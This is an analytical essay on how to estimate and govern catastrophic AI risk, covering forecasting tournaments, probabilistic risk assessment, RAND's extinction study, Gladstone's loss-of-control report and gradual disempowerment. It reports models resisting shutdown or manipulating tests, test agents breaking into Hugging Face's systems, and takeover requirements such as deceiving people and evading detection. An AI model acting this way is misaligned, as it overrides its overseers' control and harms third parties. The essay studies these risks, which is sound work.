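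The specialists gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that superforecasters gave it. All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. They therefore favour the specialists by less than the roughly 65 to 1 that four independent results would give. They are still a good reason to discount superforecasters' estimates of the pace of AI, especially those made in 2022.

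The specialists' advantage in forecasting AI progress is weaker evidence about their forecasts of catastrophe, because someone can expect rapid progress and also expect people to control it. The specialists also had no such advantage on the other topics. Both they and the superforecasters were too optimistic about green technology, and the specialists' errors were larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and specialists $3.50. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

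Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so the record does not yet show whom to believe about 2100. This is the result most damaging to the forecasters' case. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts did about one standard deviation better than a typical individual, and perhaps slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat a rule that extended existing trends.

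More results will come in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and specialists 9%, that Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Even these results may not show whether the participants most worried about AI or those least worried are right about the next eighty years, because the two groups made surprisingly similar predictions about the near future.

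So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the existing figures can't support a precise risk estimate, but some decisions don't need one. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. It is worth buying if that chance is above 0.02%. The two tournament groups put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and 12%, and if the disaster were as likely as either figure, the safeguard would be well worth buying. If the same safeguard cost $1 trillion, the chance would have to be above 20%, so it would not be worth buying on either estimate. At $250 billion, the chance would have to be above 5%, so the decision would depend on which group was right. Rough probabilities are useful for showing which decisions depend on that disagreement.

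### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers have long used a third approach, probabilistic risk assessment, which combines RAND's preferred storylines with the numerical estimates it avoided. Analysts list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each step is. The method gained prominence in the American space programme during Apollo. Nuclear engineers use it to estimate how often a chain of failures would damage a reactor's core, and to see which step an extra pump or valve would interrupt.

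In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a version of probabilistic risk assessment for general-purpose AI. Assessors begin with what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, then trace paths from these features to harm in the wider world. They combine this analysis with test results, record the assumptions behind each judgement, and produce a report card with an overall risk level. The researchers have made a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators.

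Wisakanto and colleagues explain why the traditional method does not transfer directly to AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, cables and switches, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates, but nobody can divide a neural network this way. An AI system may also develop ways of failing that its designers never listed. They compare this to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic during operation.

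One proposed solution is to ask for broad bands of likelihood, such as "between 1% and 10%", instead of single figures. Suppose a cyber catastrophe requires a model with a certain ability (10–100%), a criminal who gets past its safeguards (1–10%), and defenders who fail to stop the attack (1–10%). Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.001%, and multiplying the highest gives 1%. The highest estimate is a thousand times the lowest, a range hardly narrower than the disagreement between surveys.

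This lets people see where the uncertainty comes from and reduce it one step at a time. If tests showed that the model definitely had the ability, the range would shrink to 0.01–1%. A tester who learned how often criminals get past the safeguards could narrow it further. Someone who disagreed with the result would have to say which step was wrong, whereas two survey respondents who write 1% and 20% may never discover why they differ.

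The method also suits the study of amplifiers. An analyst can estimate the same chain for a criminal with AI and for one without it, and the ratio between the two results is *k* for that route. The uncertainty in steps that AI doesn't change cancels out, so the analyst can estimate *k* much more precisely than the risk itself. The analyst still has to judge the untested steps, with the same biases as a survey respondent, and the total covers only the routes that someone thought to include.

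## Whether AI is only an amplifier or also a separate source of catastrophe

The multiplier *k* works for a biological attack, because people could carry one out without AI, but it can't represent the risk of a disaster that only AI could cause, such as a takeover by an AI system. The baseline risk *p* of such a disaster is zero, so *kp* is zero however large *k* is.

An assessor who takes such a disaster seriously needs a second term. Let *q* be the annual probability of a catastrophe that only AI could cause. If it is independent of the disaster that AI amplifies, the chance of at least one of them in a year is

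1 − (1 − *kp*)(1 − *q*).

The invented disaster used earlier had a 20.2% chance of happening within 30 years, given a baseline of 0.5% a year and a multiplier of 1.5. Adding a *q* of 0.1% a year raises that chance to about 22.6%. Officials who describe AI only as an amplifier in effect set *q* to zero.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

The best evidence for leaving out *q* comes from a 2025 RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the three-person team, described the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

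The table combines Vermeer's explanations with the study findings reported in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

| Scenario | Main obstacle to extinction | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone or contaminate all farmland | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Some communities would isolate themselves, and a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive | The team could not rule out extinction or determine whether it was likely |
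| Malicious geoengineering | Someone would have to make huge amounts of very powerful greenhouse gases without being stopped | A true extinction threat, but with an unclear role for AI |

The geoengineering scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. But people with the same factories could make the same gases without AI, so the danger in this scenario comes more from the gases than from AI. The finding therefore supports the view that AI acts through other hazards.

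The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of killing everyone
- control over important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain its power supply and computers had died

They thought the attempt would fail if any of these four abilities were missing. If each had an independent 20% chance of being present, the chance of having all four would be 0.16%. But the abilities probably aren't independent. An AI that could persuade people to help might also get them to give it control of factories and build robots to maintain its computers. If one ability nearly always brought the others with it, the combined chance would be close to 20%.

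The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns the public about existential risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone to take control. It pointed out that the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. It argued that an AI in control could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The group also saw no reason why a highly capable AI would limit itself to three hazards.

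The Dutch example is weaker than it looks, because the bombing came during a German invasion and the death toll excludes soldiers. An AI would need some equivalent of an occupying army. But the main objection is sound, because RAND's researchers studied only extinction, not a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

AI acts through other hazards almost by definition, because software can physically harm people only through machines, weapons or other people. Dictators also kill through soldiers and famine, but historians still hold them responsible. To decide whether AI is a separate source of risk, an assessor should ask who or what chose the harmful action, as well as how it caused damage.

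### The case for loss of control

In February 2024, eight months before RAND presented its assessment of six hazards, the US State Department received *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report that treated loss of control as a danger in its own right. It warned of "WMD-like and WMD-enabling" risks, where WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction. AI would be a separate source of risk if it were itself comparable to such a weapon, and an amplifier if it helped someone make one.

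A Gladstone AI report defines loss of control as a future AI becoming so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". It also warns that advanced systems may be uncontrollable if developers keep using current techniques. Gladstone, a four-person company that briefs officials, produced the report under a $250,000 contract, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*.

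One of their sources is a 2019 mathematical paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues on why systems with many different goals might all seek power. As a simplified example, suppose an AI can end up in any of ten situations, one of which is being switched off, and developers choose its goal at random. Being switched off would be the best outcome for only one goal in ten, so the other nine would give the AI a reason to avoid shutdown. It can't achieve most goals while it is off, so it would have this reason even if it didn't fear death or dislike people.

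Developers don't choose goals at random, though. They can train a system to accept shutdown, and a trained system may not pursue any goal as consistently as the mathematics assumes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) reports that models have resisted shutdown or manipulated tests in controlled experiments. Critics reply that many of these experiments use artificial situations that encourage such behaviour, so they don't show how often it would happen in normal use.

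Harris and colleagues spoke to more than 200 people, including government officials and contacts at leading AI companies. These contacts may know about problems that companies haven't published, but outsiders can't easily check their claims. Egan reports in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that experts at the companies privately estimated a 4% to 20% chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. Nobody has identified such an incident, but a year without one would be the most likely result even if the 20% estimate had been correct. Gladstone warned that the estimates were informal and probably biased.

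The US government thus paid for two reports in 2024 that reached very different conclusions. Harris and colleagues at Gladstone saw a "clear and urgent need" for the government to intervene, while Willis and colleagues at RAND found no compelling evidence that a takeover could occur within 30 years. They disagreed partly because the RAND team used published research and Gladstone relied heavily on interviews. They also treated missing evidence differently. Gladstone wanted a wide margin of safety because a loss of control might be irreversible, whereas the RAND team advised governments to plan for a hazard once they had enough evidence to assess it.

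Both reports carry disclaimers that they don't represent government policy, so their different conclusions aren't evidence that the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security disagreed. The difference does show how much an assessment's conclusions can depend on the choice of researchers and methods.

### Harm that builds up slowly

People could also lose control of AI gradually. Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and cites similar work on "decisive" and "accumulative" existential risk, terms that the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh introduced. In her accumulative scenario, many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken a society until a moderate shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

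Suppose a country can withstand any shock less severe than one that comes once in 200 years. Its chance of collapse is 0.5% a year, or 14% over 30 years. If AI slowly weakened its institutions until a once-in-20-years shock could cause collapse, the chance would rise to 5% a year, or about 79% over 30 years. Shocks would be no more frequent, and investigators might blame the collapse on a drought or a bank failure.

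In Kasirzadeh's scenario, AI therefore acts largely as an amplifier, by weakening a society's ability to respond. An assessor who scored each harm separately could miss the risk, because no single harm would be catastrophic alone.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a different process, which wouldn't require any AI system to rebel or even break a rule. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI could do the same work more cheaply, institutions would depend less on people and might gradually stop serving their interests. Companies and governments that kept people in charge could lose out to competitors that didn't.

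For example, suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If AI replaced so many workers that this share fell to 10%, with taxes on AI companies making up the difference, a general strike would cost the government much less. Citizens could still vote, but politicians would have less financial reason to fear them. Some states with large oil revenues already depend little on their citizens' taxes, and political scientists have long argued that this makes them less accountable.

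Kulveit and colleagues may underestimate people's ability to respond. Voters could tax AI companies and share the revenue while they still have influence, and AI could help ordinary people understand policies or organise against them. Norway has also remained a democracy while managing large oil revenues, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and not every country would start with them.

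There is little evidence yet that this process has begun on a large scale. Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment, but the theory is mainly about much more capable systems. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the harm belongs in *q*, because AI would cause it without making another disaster worse.

### The normal-technology view

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne reduce the argument for existential risk from AI to two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must reject at least one of them.

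Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the first premise. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with earlier technologies that changed society over decades. Electricity, for example, greatly raised productivity only after companies reorganised their factories around it. A model may gain a new ability suddenly, but hospitals and power companies still have to test it, train staff and decide how far to trust it. This gives people time to notice and correct problems.

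Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, summarises preparation for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track". He and Kapoor favour resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They think drastic measures to control superintelligent AI could make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Restricting advanced AI to a few companies, for example, would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same failures.

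However, they describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities. A reader could agree that AI will probably spread slowly and still think there is a 10% chance that it won't. The most likely outcome is therefore a poor guide to the size of a catastrophic risk.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without first aligning its goals with their own. Much of the disagreement is about where powerful AI would first have an effect. Slow adoption by hospitals wouldn't delay an AI company that used its own systems to develop better ones.

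### A framework for old and new risks

In May 2026, the Federation of American Scientists tried to combine these positions in one framework. This followed workshops on biology, computer security, nuclear weapons and military AI that more than 300 people attended. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded the work, though the researchers say the views are their own.

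The researchers describe three camps. People in the "mirage" camp think AI is overhyped and worry about fraud and wasted investment. The "normal technology" camp worries mainly about accidents and misuse as AI spreads. The "autonomous power" camp thinks AI systems could become independent actors. The researchers draw mainly on the last two and don't try to decide which is correct.

To analyse a risk from either point of view, they use the formula mentioned earlier in connection with their briefing book:

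risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Because the formula multiplies its parts, modest changes in all of them can have a large combined effect. If AI raised each of the three parts by 20%, the total risk would rise by about 73% (1.2³ = 1.728). The formula is therefore useful for studying amplification, as long as readers don't take the result too literally. The researchers warn that the parts can affect one another, for example when attackers change their methods in response to a new defence.

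New risks fit the formula less easily. The researchers also define threat as intent multiplied by capability. If only human intent counts, an AI that caused harm nobody intended would score zero for intent, and the formula would give a total risk of zero. They respond that the line between threat and vulnerability can blur. A weakness in how people supervise a powerful AI could turn the AI itself into a threat. This description is sensible, but it doesn't give an assessor a number to put in the formula.

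They also draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures combine in systems so complex and closely connected that operators can't stop the damage from spreading. Several AI agents could cause such an accident even if each behaved as expected. Studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control suggest that well-run organisations can operate dangerous systems safely, but they need time to notice warning signs, and a race between AI companies may leave too little.

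The framework's most practical part is a set of questions for policymakers. They should ask whether a proposal treats people, people using AI, or AI systems as the actor that matters. They should also ask what evidence would change their minds, and whether it would arrive before the harm became hard to reverse. Two officials who disagree about superintelligence could still agree on better testing, because both could use the results.

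### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Two months earlier, the Federation of American Scientists had described early AI agents as a limited preview of what happens when people set a broad goal and let the system choose the steps. An agent with that freedom may choose a harmful step that nobody asked for.

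The attack is in one respect stronger evidence than the controlled experiments described above, because the agents entered a real company's systems. But it happened during a test, so it doesn't show how agents would behave in ordinary use.

The attack meets the first half of the definition of loss of control, because the agents acted outside human direction. A break-in doesn't by itself meet the second half, which is that people can't readily stop or correct the AI. A developer can switch off agents running on its own computers once it notices what they are doing, but would find it much harder to stop copies running elsewhere.

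The attack also doesn't fit neatly into either category of risk. Breaking into a company's computers is an old kind of harm, and better defences at Hugging Face might have prevented it. But without the agents there would have been no attacker, so *k* has no baseline to multiply. The case is therefore good evidence that *q* is above zero for unauthorised cyberattacks, though it doesn't show the same for catastrophes.

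The attack also falls far short of meeting RAND's four requirements. Breaking into a company's computers doesn't give an AI control over weapons or factories, and it isn't evidence that the AI aims to kill everyone or could keep operating without human maintainers. It is somewhat relevant to the remaining requirement, which includes avoiding detection, but getting past one company's defences is much easier than hiding a plan for extinction from the whole world.

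One attack also can't show how often agents behave this way. A break-in would suggest a common problem if it happened once in ten similar tests, but a rare one if it happened once in 10,000. Even a rare failure could matter if companies used agents widely. At a rate of one in 10,000, a million similar runs would produce about 100 break-ins.

The attack partly weakens and partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents attacked it during testing, before any customer had to decide whether to trust them. But the attack fell far short of a catastrophe, so developers and regulators have a chance to learn from it, which is the kind of gradual correction Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

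### Owners, plans and safeguards

How officials classify AI affects who has to act. The table shows what would follow from each view.

| View of AI | Who would be responsible | What a response plan would cover | Suitable safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It amplifies other hazards | The departments for health, energy, defence and so on | The effects of an epidemic, power cut or other disaster | Disease surveillance, DNA screening, stronger computer security |
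| It could escape control suddenly | A body with authority over AI developers | Finding the system, shutting it down and getting help from other countries | Testing before release, limits on what agents can access, constant monitoring |
| It could disempower people slowly | Parliaments, courts and economic regulators, probably with no single owner | Little, because there is no single emergency | Competition law, taxes on AI companies, human control of important decisions |

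Without a clear classification, each department can assume that AI is another department's responsibility. When Gladstone's founders began briefing US officials in 2021, many agreed that the risks were serious but said other teams or departments were responsible, TIME reported. The founders eventually found a State Department bureau that dealt with emerging technologies and weapons of mass destruction. In the UK, the science department includes loss-of-control scenarios in its risk register, but emergency planners have not included any in the national register.

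The attack on Hugging Face shows why the risk needs two owners, an official responsible for computer security and an AI regulator. The security official would help Hugging Face repair its defences, but might have no power to inspect OpenAI's tests. The regulator could require OpenAI to isolate its agents properly, but couldn't protect every company the agents might reach. Someone would also need to pass information between the two officials quickly, so that a developer could check its own agents as soon as a victim reported an attack.

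Response plans for loss of control are still at an early stage. Harris and colleagues proposed warning signs and scenario-based contingency plans. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommended that governments and developers build strong safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start. That advice would help prevent an incident, but planners also need to decide who can order a shutdown and what happens if a hospital relies on the system.

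Some safeguards make sense whether AI only amplifies catastrophic risks or is also a separate source of them. Vermeer supports reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, which would help whether or not AI was involved. He also thinks AI safety research is worth supporting even for people who doubt that AI could cause extinction. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to national AI strategies.

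Other measures are much harder to agree on. Gladstone recommended that Congress ban training models with more than a certain amount of computing power, and that officials urgently consider outlawing publishing the weights of powerful models, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy. Greg Allen, an AI policy expert in Washington, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the training ban. He also wondered whether developers of open models would move to Europe.

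An official who sees AI mainly as an amplifier has to weigh how much open models help attackers against how much they help defenders. If people could also lose control of AI itself, publishing a model carries a further risk, because nobody can recall every copy of a dangerous one. A government that is unsure could require developers to delay publication while independent testers examine a model, since it can allow publication later but can't undo it. The delay would also disadvantage small companies and poorer countries, which may depend on free models to defend themselves.
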